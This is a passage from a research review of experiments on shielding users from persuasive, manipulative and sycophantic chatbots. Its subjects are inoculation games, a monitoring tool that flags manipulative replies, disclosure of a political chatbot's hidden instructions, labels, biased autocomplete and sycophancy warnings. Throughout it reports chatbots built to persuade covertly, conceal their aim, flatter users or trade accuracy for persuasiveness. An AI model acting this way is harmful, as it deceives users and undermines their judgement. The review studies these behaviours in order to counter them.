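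Other parts of the tutorial could have produced the effect. Players saw manipulative dialogue and wrote a persuasive message, much as players of *Bad News* do. The tutorial also told them that models can personalize emotional appeals. An interactive game may leave people more alert than a video, too. To isolate the effect of the lesson about training, researchers would need a version of *LLMimic* without the material on persuasion.

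Participants also had only a pretend $100, so refusing had no real consequences, and people who had just learned about AI persuasion may have guessed that the researchers hoped they would resist. In the manipulation scenario, the instructions told both groups that the chatbot might try to get their money and urged them to be careful, so the comparison there shows what the tutorial added to that warning. The researchers analysed 274 of the 469 people who began the study, after removing those who dropped out or failed attention checks. This could have made the groups less comparable if the tutorial and the video drove away different kinds of people.

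The tutorial reduced the success rates of the charity and the manipulative chatbot by six or seven percentage points each, although both estimates are uncertain. Fan and colleagues accept that it may build general resistance instead of discernment. They take some encouragement from the amounts given, because among people who gave anything, those who had played *LLMimic* gave more to charity ($72 against $63) and less to the manipulative chatbot ($43 against $61). However, only 11 people in each group paid the manipulative chatbot, and a comparison limited to people who paid is no longer randomized.

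In the hotel scenario, people who had played the *LLMimic* tutorial rated the chatbot as more truthful (6.2 against 5.3 out of 7) and more persuasive (5.2 against 4.4) than people who had not, yet fewer of them chose the hotel it promoted. A company that judged the tutorial by users' opinions of the chatbot could have concluded that it made them more gullible.

A standard conversion gives the *LLMimic* result a d of about 0.3, with an interval from almost zero to 0.6. This is close to the 0.25 for the short intent disclosure that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people before a political chat. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that 15 minutes of general training protects people much better than a few sentences about the chatbot they are about to use. Unlike a notice, the training could help with assistants whose owners disclose nothing.

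### Briefings before the conversation and alerts during it

Someone who has learned about a manipulative technique still has to notice it during a conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a briefing before the conversation with alerts during it. Their browser tool, *AI Watchdog*, uses a separate language model to check each of the chatbot's replies for five manipulative patterns: sycophancy, favouring a brand, pretending to have human feelings or experiences, slipping in content the user did not ask for, and harmful guidance. When it detects one, an animated dog alerts the user.

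The researchers divided 150 people among five groups. Everyone planned a trip and did research for a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative patterns. One group had no protection, two received a briefing on the patterns beforehand, and two received alerts as the patterns appeared. Within each pair, one version invited people to reflect and the other required them to respond, a method known as cognitive forcing.

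Without protection, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained such a pattern. Alerts that required no response reduced this significantly, to 53.7%. With alerts that required a response, people followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either figure. Neither briefing reduced compliance significantly.

With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from the briefings. It establishes that one kind of alert worked, but not that alerts work better than prebunking. It is plausible that they do, because a user who gets an alert does not have to spot the pattern herself.

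People rarely recognized the patterns on their own, even after a briefing. They could flag suspicious replies, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one. The successful alerts did not significantly increase flagging or people's reported awareness of manipulation. These alerts apparently made people less willing to follow the recommendations, but no better at identifying what was wrong with them. In the emotional-language studies, by contrast, people learned to spot the technique but did not judge claims more accurately.

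Alerts depend on a classifier's judgment of what counts as sycophancy or brand bias, and the human coders who checked the conversations did not always agree that a scripted pattern had appeared. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a monitoring system that made mistakes steered people away from accurate information. Their main result covers only recommendations with a manipulative pattern, so it does not show whether alerts also made people reject good suggestions. A company that profits from the chatbot's recommendations also has little reason to run a monitor that interrupts them.

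Sycophancy was the hardest pattern to notice. People flagged 4% of sycophantic replies, compared with 14% of replies in which the chatbot pretended to be human, and they followed 77% of the recommendations that came with sycophancy. Inoculation, like forewarning, prepares people for an attack on their beliefs. Sycophantic replies support those beliefs, so inoculation against them would have to teach users to argue against their own side.

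Komissarov recognizes part of this difficulty. He notes that classical inoculation protects an existing attitude, while users of AI need the new skill of judging when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask a human expert. He also suspects that a short game may not be enough, and that people may need to rely on a chatbot, suffer some consequence and adjust. His course puts students through such failures in stages, starting with creative tasks where little can go wrong. He reports that students became more selective, but only from informal observations of his own classes, and he presents inoculation against AI sycophancy as an untested proposal.

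### How long the protection lasted

Banas and Rains found that inoculation worked about as well after some days as it did immediately, but weakened after two weeks. In a 2021 paper, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues followed players of *Bad News* for longer. In their first experiment, players still rated fake news as less reliable three months later, but the researchers had tested them repeatedly, which may have served as a reminder. In a second experiment without regular testing, the effect faded within about two months.

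Even the three-month result may reflect lasting suspicion rather than skill. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of the first experiment, the 58 players had an AUC of 0.88 before the game and the same average across all the later tests. Their bias score rose from −0.16 to 0.14, while the control group's rose only from −0.21 to −0.14.

The chatbot trials don't show whether protection lasts. Participants met the persuasive chatbot shortly after *LLMimic*, and the *AI Watchdog* results cover choices made while the tool was running. Fan and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), which reviews ways to counter propaganda, reports that inoculation tends to wear off unless people repeat it. It also warns that inoculation can backfire if people distrust the lesson and see it as an attempt to manipulate them. Users might well see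 a lesson on manipulation that way if it comes from the company whose chatbot they are using.

Live alerts do not require the user to remember anything, but they may still lose their effect. Research on computer security, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues also review, shows that people gradually stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly, although varying a warning's appearance slows the decline.

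## Trials that disclosed a political chatbot's intent

A notice about one particular chatbot is quicker to read and easier to apply than games and tutorials that prepare people for persuasive AI in general. Some of the best tests of such notices involve chatbots that argue about politics. In two sets of experiments from 2026, a notice shown just before the conversation cut the chatbot's influence by roughly half. Labels that only identified the persuader as an AI usually had little effect, and warnings about a biased writing assistant had no measurable benefit.

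### How far political chatbots move opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position. The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points towards that position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the shift remained a month later.

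Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective of eight persuasion strategies. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. The researchers also optimized the chatbot directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's opinion, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies. This added 2.3 points with open-source models. Both methods tended to make the chatbot less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

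Even very skilled people persuade less well than AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare in advance. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. The AI lost its advantage over debaters, even ones who had trained against it, when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths. The AI therefore seems to persuade largely by supplying more information than a person can.

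### Labels that identify the persuader as an AI

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, others read that a human policy expert had, and the rest were not told who wrote it. Opinions moved 9.74 points on average. Average movement differed by 0.11 points (interval −1.73 to 1.96) between the AI-label and no-label groups, so the label is unlikely to have removed even a fifth of the effect.

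Among readers who saw the AI label, 95% believed an AI had written the message, compared with only 31% of those who saw no label. Readers apparently did not see AI authorship as a reason to doubt the argument. However, the label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for conversations. 955 people described a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, with no significant difference between the AI and expert groups. In the expert group, only 45% clearly described their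 partner as human afterwards and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

An AI label did weaken persuasion in an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) found that people who thought they were debating a human lost 5.88 points more confidence in the theory than people who knew they were debating an AI (interval 2.58 to 9.17). The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which would have widened the gap if sceptical people are also harder to persuade. However, those excluded had begun with similar confidence in their theories. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may judge an AI more harshly on health, or may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment.

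Both experiments on conspiracy theories compared an AI label with a description that hid the AI, rather than with an ordinary chatbot window. Telling people that they are talking to an AI may therefore protect them from a bot that poses as a human, but the experiments provide little evidence about assistants such as ChatGPT, whose users already know this. In the COVID-19 experiment, people who knew they were talking to an AI were also less responsive to a correction of a false belief.

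### Showing users the chatbot's instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared an AI label with an intent disclosure in July 2026, the week before the European rule on AI labels took effect. They gave a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, the fact-based instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025. They took 60 policy positions from that study that had produced large shifts. Each of the 1,500 British participants discussed one position with the chatbot for two to six rounds, and the researchers described the conversation as outreach from a campaign.

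One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with an AI label for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner with the same message throughout the chat. The third group's card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to mention this. The card named the position the chatbot would support, quoted the main part of the chatbot's instructions, and said it would use facts, data and expert opinions. Their banner repeated that the chatbot was meant to change their opinion.

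In the table, the changes in support are simple averages, and the other rows are estimates from the researchers' statistical models for a person who began neutral about the policy.

| Outcome | No notice | AI label | AI label and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Persuasion knowledge (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Counterarguing (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
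| Feeling that the chatbot tried to manipulate them (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | 63.1 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Anger (1–7) | 1.72 | 1.74 | 1.87 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Willingness to penalize the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

The AI label alone changed almost nothing. Equivalence tests ruled out effects larger than 3.7 points on persuasion, 5.2 points on warmth and 0.4 points on perceived manipulation. Of the people who saw the label, 98% remembered it. But in the group without a label, 98% also knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the label failed because it repeated what people already knew. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the label in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment gave most readers new information and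 still had no significant effect.

The largest standardized change after the intent disclosure was in persuasion knowledge, measured by questions such as whether people had noticed the chatbot trying to persuade them (d = 0.49). This fits Friestad and Wright's model. People also reported more counterarguing, and their messages support this. Of the group that saw the instructions, 15.5% wrote an explicit disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of the group without a notice. Anger did not rise significantly compared with the AI label alone. As in Wood and Quinn's meta-analyses, resistance seems to have come more from thinking of objections than from resenting the pressure. However, the researchers asked about counterarguing only after measuring opinions, so they could not test whether the objections caused the resistance.

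The disclosure also damaged the campaign's reputation. People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and were more likely to call it untrustworthy or want it held to account. A campaign that discloses its chatbot's instructions therefore loses influence and goodwill, which gives it a reason to withhold them or describe them vaguely. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recommend making such disclosures binding and open to audit, because otherwise users have to rely on what the deployer chooses to report.

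In this trial, the notice mostly protected people from one-sided arguments rather than false ones. An automated fact-checker rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims accurate, so some participants may have discounted facts that should have changed their minds.

### A general warning may do as well

A notice may not have to quote any instructions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) wrote a general warning of a few sentences. It explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong or unbalanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. It did not mention what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

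In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome scale combined answers to four housing questions with a choice between two organizations to receive $100. The warning reduced the chatbot's influence on this scale by 1.81 points out of 100 (interval 0.74 to 2.89).

In the second experiment, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the change in opinion by 3.23 points, which was not quite statistically significant (interval −0.04 to 6.51). A specific warning, which added that the AI had instructions to make the person agree or disagree with the question, reduced it by 3.50 points (interval 0.06 to 6.93).

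Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The evidence that the warnings worked is strong, but the size of the percentage reduction is less certain than the interval suggests. When the researchers combined the results in points, the average reduction was 2.06, only about a quarter of the 8.42-point average change without a warning. A quarter is not a better estimate, because the two averages weight the topics differently and the 8.42 is very imprecise (0.50 to 16.34).

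The percentages may be too high because the second experiment had only about 27 people per group for each topic. If the unwarned people on one topic happened to move unusually far, the warning would look more effective on that topic. The percentage would also look more precise, so it would get more weight in the combined estimate. But the percentages could also be too low. The chatbot argued against most people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even without persuasion. Some of the 8.42-point change was therefore probably not persuasion, in which case the warnings removed a larger share of the real effect.

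The general and specific warnings did not differ significantly (p = 0.86), but this is weak evidence that they work equally well. The reported figures imply an interval of about 3 points on either side of the difference, almost as large as the effect of either warning, so a modest benefit from naming the direction remains quite possible.

If the extra detail did add little, one reason could be that participants soon saw which side the chatbot was on, much as Facebook users could already tell when a brand had posted its own advertisement. A specific disclosure might help more when the goal is harder to see, such as when an assistant gradually steers a conversation about a user's health.

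Together with the results for AI labels, these experiments suggest that a notice needs to mention persuasion or bias to protect users, but perhaps not the chatbot's exact instructions. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise reports that people given reason to think a chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive.

General trust in AI fell by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale after the warnings, which was not significant (interval −2.35 to 0.69). The warnings therefore did not cause a large immediate loss of trust. But participants read them once, just before talking to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. If every assistant carried the same text, users would also see it before many ordinary conversations, and might ignore it or distrust honest answers.

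### A biased writing assistant

Warnings did not protect people from persuasion when the AI never openly argued with them. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and their colleagues published two experiments on writing assistants in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the experiments worked. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote without help. Others could press the tab key to accept suggested phrases of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour the tests. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing.

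On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote without help. That is about 12 points on a 100-point scale, close to the shift in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial without a notice. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions.

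The second experiment had 1,097 participants, who wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. This time GPT-4 supplied the suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone who typed "In my view" might see the assistant complete the sentence with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. The researchers warned some people before they wrote and debriefed others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in opinion. About three-quarters of the people who used the assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

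The wording of the warning may be part of the explanation, but accounts of it differ. Dolan describes an explicit warning about the tool's bias. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, Naaman recalls telling people to be careful because the AI would be biased, but the article describes a warning about misinformation. Science News compares the warning to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. People who expect mistakes will look for false statements, which a biased suggestion may not contain.

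People may also be less able to resist biased writing suggestions because they are producing the argument themselves, whereas someone reading a chatbot's argument can think of objections to it. Williams-Ceci mentions that writers might adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the AI's arguments come to mind more easily. Warning them about the tool does not obviously prevent any of these, and composing sentences may distract them from the warning. Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning alongside each biased suggestion, which would be closer to the banner that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept on the screen.

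The warnings may still have had a modest benefit, which the researchers could have missed because they divided 1,097 people among several groups and four topics. A reduction by half, as in the political conversations, would have been easier to detect. The encouraging results from political debates may not apply when people use assistants to draft emails, essays and posts, as they often do.

### What would differ outside the experiments

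Both successful notices combined several messages. In the British trial, people may have reacted most strongly to learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. If so, the same notice would have had less effect for a chatbot that argued its case openly. Orchinik and Rand's notice mentioned honest mistakes as well as manipulation. Researchers would have to test the messages separately to find out which ones matter.

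Participants in these experiments also had little opportunity to ignore the notice or the chatbot. They had to complete two rounds of conversation in the British trial and three in the American ones. Even with the card on screen for ten seconds, only 79% of the people who saw the instructions remembered the disclosure afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who remembered it, assuming it affected no one else. The reduction for the whole group was about 6.7 points. A notice that users can dismiss with one click would probably reach fewer of them.

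A real user could protect herself completely by closing the chat after reading the notice. The trial showed little sign of this, though paid participants had a reason to stay. People who had seen the instructions wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice (3.4 against 3.0), perhaps because they wanted to argue.

Participants' opinions may also have changed more than their answers showed. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is meant to change her mind may guess that the researchers are studying resistance, or may not want to seem gullible, and so report less change than she feels. Psychologists call this a demand effect. The higher rate of disagreement in the chats suggests that the notice affected more than the final ratings, but people could also have disagreed because they thought the researchers expected it. The $100 donation in the housing experiment gave people a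 reason to answer sincerely, although it made up only a fifth of the outcome.

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that adapted to participants' physiological responses. The researchers disclosed the adaptation halfway through the session. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved no differently from before. Since everyone learned of the adaptation at the same point, the lower ratings could also reflect fatigue or the order of the conversations.

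Opinions may also be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), chatbots asked British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, this raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, though both estimates rest on few data points. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

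The chatbots gained most of their extra signatures from people who already supported the cause. A notice that works by prompting objections might do little for these people, who have few objections to make. Orchinik and Rand's results can't test this, because their chatbots argued against the user's view unless the user started near the middle of the scale. In the trial by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, the chatbot argued for its assigned position whatever the user thought, so some participants already agreed with it. The researchers found no sign that the notice increased anger or counterarguing more among opponents than among supporters, but they did not make this comparison for the change in opinion.

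Each participant had only one conversation, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. Part of a chatbot's influence can last for a month, but these trials don't show whether the benefit of a notice lasts as long. The sleeper-effect research gives some reason to think it might, because the notices came before the arguments. Repeated use is more worrying, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that their disclosure could lose its effect as people get used to it. People seem especially likely to skip a card with a long block of instructions after seeing it many times.

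### The influence that remains

The political chatbot moved people 6.3 points even with its instructions on display. In the experiments with elite debaters, ordinary people moved others 4.7 points and the debaters moved them 8.3. The comparison is rough, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which people are easy to persuade and had no control group that talked about something else. Still, it suggests that a chatbot that clearly discloses its intent can be about as persuasive as a person who doesn't.

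Some of this remaining influence may be harmless. The chatbot gave people mostly accurate facts, many of which they may not have known. It would be unreasonable to ignore a relevant fact just because a campaign supplied it. The trial does not show whether participants discounted the chatbot's claims too much or too little, because these policy questions have no agreed correct answer.

A campaign could also adapt its chatbot to the notice, as human advisers adapted their advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. It could instruct the chatbot to admit its aim at the start, present a few points against its own side and address the user's suspicion directly. Better instructions or a reward model for persuasion might not be enough alone to offset the reduction of nearly 7 points, since Hackenburg and colleagues gained only 2.3 points from such methods in 2025. But their users had received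 no such notice, and a reward model trained on conversations with warned users might recover more.

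## Trials that warned users about flattering chatbots

The political chatbots mostly argued against people's views, so warned users had something to resist, whereas a flattering chatbot agrees with the user. In a trial with 2,610 people, warnings made users think less of a flattering chatbot but had no clear effect on how much it influenced them.

### What flattery does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that all of these posters were, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models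 also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

These models included GPT-4o, which is now old. Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance, and found sycophancy in 9% of them overall but in 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026). The two sets of figures are hard to compare, partly because sycophancy has no consistent definition, as *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out.

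Cheng and her co-authors then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering version were more convinced they were in the right, by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received flattery apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use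 it again.

These differences combine two effects, because a disapproving chatbot may make people doubt themselves just as a flattering one reassures them. No group decided without AI, and none used a neutral chatbot. The researchers had found that people often read neutral replies as mild approval.

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts also tested a kind of identity disclosure. An AI wrote all the replies, but half the participants read that a person had written theirs. Those who believed an AI had written the reply trusted it less and rated it lower in quality. Flattery still influenced both groups' judgement of the conflict about equally, though with 801 people the experiment could have missed a modest difference. People who found the adviser more objective were influenced more, which gave some reason to hope that a warning could weaken the influence of flattery by making the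 chatbot seem less objective.

### Flattering advice can still improve a decision

A sycophantic chatbot does not always push people further in the direction they were already leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what a stock would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without chatting.

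The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. In tasks with a correct answer, their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann think the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh its slant. The more sycophantic version reduced the convergence, but even this version did not significantly drive people apart compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected AI advice to drive people apart.

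The result probably applies less to quarrels than to investments. A chatbot can give an investor new information about risk, but its only information about a user's sister is what the user has typed, so it has much less to offset its bias. Still, someone in the experiment who responded to a crude warning by ignoring the ordinary chatbot would have made slightly worse decisions.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people enjoyed the more sycophantic version less and thought it less useful. This is compatible with Cheng's finding that people prefer flattery, because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng's participants preferred approval to disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's compared an ordinary, fairly agreeable model with a more fawning one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports a similar pattern among 200 participants, who each discussed policy questions with one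 of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They rated a version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary model, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. How often people changed their opinions did not differ significantly between versions, although with about 50 people per version, the study could have detected only a large difference.

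### Three banners

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the most informative test of a sycophancy warning so far. They recruited 2,800 people who had been through a conflict like one of four examples, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Everyone discussed their own conflict with the same flattering chatbot for eight turns, and the analysis covered the answers of 2,610 people.

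A quarter of the participants saw no banner. Another quarter saw a banner above the chat that read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The third group saw a tendency warning, which said that the chatbot was an AI and added, "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The last group saw the same warning plus a statement that such behaviour had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The banners stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

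The AI label had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. Both tendency warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, and both made it seem less objective by the same amount (d = −0.11). The longer warning also lowered ratings of the quality of its replies (d = −0.14). Neither warning significantly changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

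The table compares these results with the effect of flattery itself. The first column of figures shows the differences that Cheng and her co-authors found in their live chat, roughly converted into d using their confidence intervals. The other two columns show the changes in Ibrahim's trial compared with no banner.

| Outcome | Flattering instead of disapproving chatbot | Tendency warning | Tendency warning with harms |
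|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | 0.27 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | 0.31 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | 0.31 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −0.26 | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The gap that Ibrahim and her co-authors describe between perception and influence is small in absolute terms. The shorter warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and participants' belief that they were right by 0.08, which was not. These estimates are too close to show that the warning affected one outcome but not the other. The trial had enough participants to detect an effect of about 0.15, and most of the effects on perception were barely larger than those on belief.

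The gap looks more convincing when each change is compared with the original effect of flattery. The shorter warning undid between a third and two-thirds of the extra trust that flattery had produced in Cheng's experiment, and about half of the extra willingness to return. It undid only about an eighth of the extra belief in being right, which is a drop of about an eighth of a point on the seven-point scale.

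### How much benefit remains possible

The confidence intervals are wide enough to include a useful effect. At the most favourable limits, the shorter banner would reduce users' belief that they were right by 0.19, or 30% of the effect of flattery in Cheng's experiment. It would increase willingness to repair by 0.17, about two-thirds of the reduction flattery caused. The corresponding limits for the longer banner are about 32% and 35%. The best estimates are much less favourable, and for the longer banner the best estimate is a slight decrease in willingness to repair.

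Even these percentages may understate what a warning could achieve. A user who saw through the flattery completely would return to the opinion she held before the chat, but she would not adopt the criticism that a disapproving chatbot might have given her. Some of the 0.63 in the table presumably comes from that criticism, which no warning could reproduce. If half of the 0.63 did, the shorter banner's favourable limit would be 60% of the effect that a warning could remove.

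This makes it difficult to say how much worse these warnings did than the political ones. Orchinik and Rand estimated that their political warnings removed about half of the chatbot's influence. Ibrahim's results suggest a much smaller reduction in the chatbot's effect on participants' belief that they were right, but they don't firmly rule out a reduction of half if that effect was small to begin with. A control group that wrote about their conflict without a chatbot would have settled this.

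Warned participants could discount what the chatbot told them, but its instructions left them little chance of getting a better answer. With an ordinary assistant, a warning might help by prompting users to ask it to be blunt or to argue the other person's side. The chatbot in the trial was instructed to treat the user's conduct as justified, not to let the user change its instructions, and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user raised it first.

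### Political discussions and a lesson in prompting

Sycophancy warnings have had disappointing results in political discussions as well as personal conflicts. Ibrahim and colleagues cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that flattering chatbots caused.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach people how to get less sycophantic answers. Their 60 participants ranked items by usefulness in imaginary survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. They did this twice before a lesson and twice after it. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing clear prompts, while the other learned to leave their own assumptions out, ask for criticism and request evidence.

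The more wrong items someone put in their first ranking, the more appeared in the chatbot's advice, and people whose errors it repeated did worse in the end. After the sycophancy lesson, the chatbot was much less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it (odds ratio 0.26, interval 0.09 to 0.73). But it still repeated wrong items somewhere in its list about as often as before, and the lesson did not significantly improve people's final rankings.

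With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement. The group that received the lesson also started with chatbot rankings closer to its own, so part of the later drop may have been a return to normal. Both groups had watched the warning video, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the prompting advice.

The lesson also depended on people leaving their opinion out of the conversation, which is easier when they ask about survival equipment than when they ask about a quarrel. A user who quarreled with her sister can avoid telling the chatbot that she was right, but she can hardly describe the quarrel without choosing which of her sister's remarks to include.

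### Why people might notice flattery and still believe it

One explanation Ibrahim and her co-authors suggest is that flattery works through feelings, while a banner appeals to deliberate judgement. They asked participants how much the chatbot made them feel understood, validated and cared for, and neither tendency warning significantly changed the answers (no effect was larger than 0.07). They also cite a 2010 paper by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta, who found that flattery still influenced people who recognized it as insincere. A user might therefore accept that the chatbot says kind things to everyone and still feel heard.

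The feeling survived the warning, but that does not prove it caused the influence. Cheng's experiments give some evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that a chatbot's warm tone causes the influence. In one experiment, half the replies were warm and human in style and half were neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If feelings matter, they seem to come from being told that one did nothing wrong, even in a cold tone. Making a chatbot less affectionate would not be enough to fix the problem.

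Another explanation is that people think the warning applies to others. Ibrahim and her co-authors mention the third-person effect, the tendency to accept that a bias affects people in general but doubt that it affects oneself. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports on work by Steve Rathje and his colleagues, who likewise describe people as blind to sycophantic AI.

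The banners warned people that the chatbot might agree with them "even when you are wrong". A user who already believes she was right can accept this and still conclude that the chatbot agreed with her because she was right. To apply the warning to herself, she would first have to suspect that she was wrong, and whether she was wrong is what she asked the chatbot. A better warning might be, "This chatbot would probably have taken your sister's side if she had written to it." From this, the user could see that the chatbot's agreement is poor evidence whether or not she was right. The informed user in Chandra and colleagues' model draws this conclusion for herself, but she knows exactly how the chatbot chooses its replies.

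People may also not want to argue with a chatbot that has just taken their side. They would have to think of objections to their own account, on behalf of someone they are angry with. This explanation fits the contrast between the political trials and the flattery trials well, but those trials differed in other ways. Orchinik and Rand told people that AI can be made to manipulate them, which sounds more threatening than a tendency to agree. Their study also measured views on policy, which may be easier to shift than people's views of their own behaviour. A cleaner test would give everyone the same warning and topic, and vary only whether the chatbot agreed with them.

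Ibrahim and her co-authors also suggest that a label might make people feel they understand the chatbot and so rely on it more. Their results give this little support. People who saw the tendency warnings trusted the chatbot less, and the estimates for their belief that they were right all pointed towards the chatbot having less influence.

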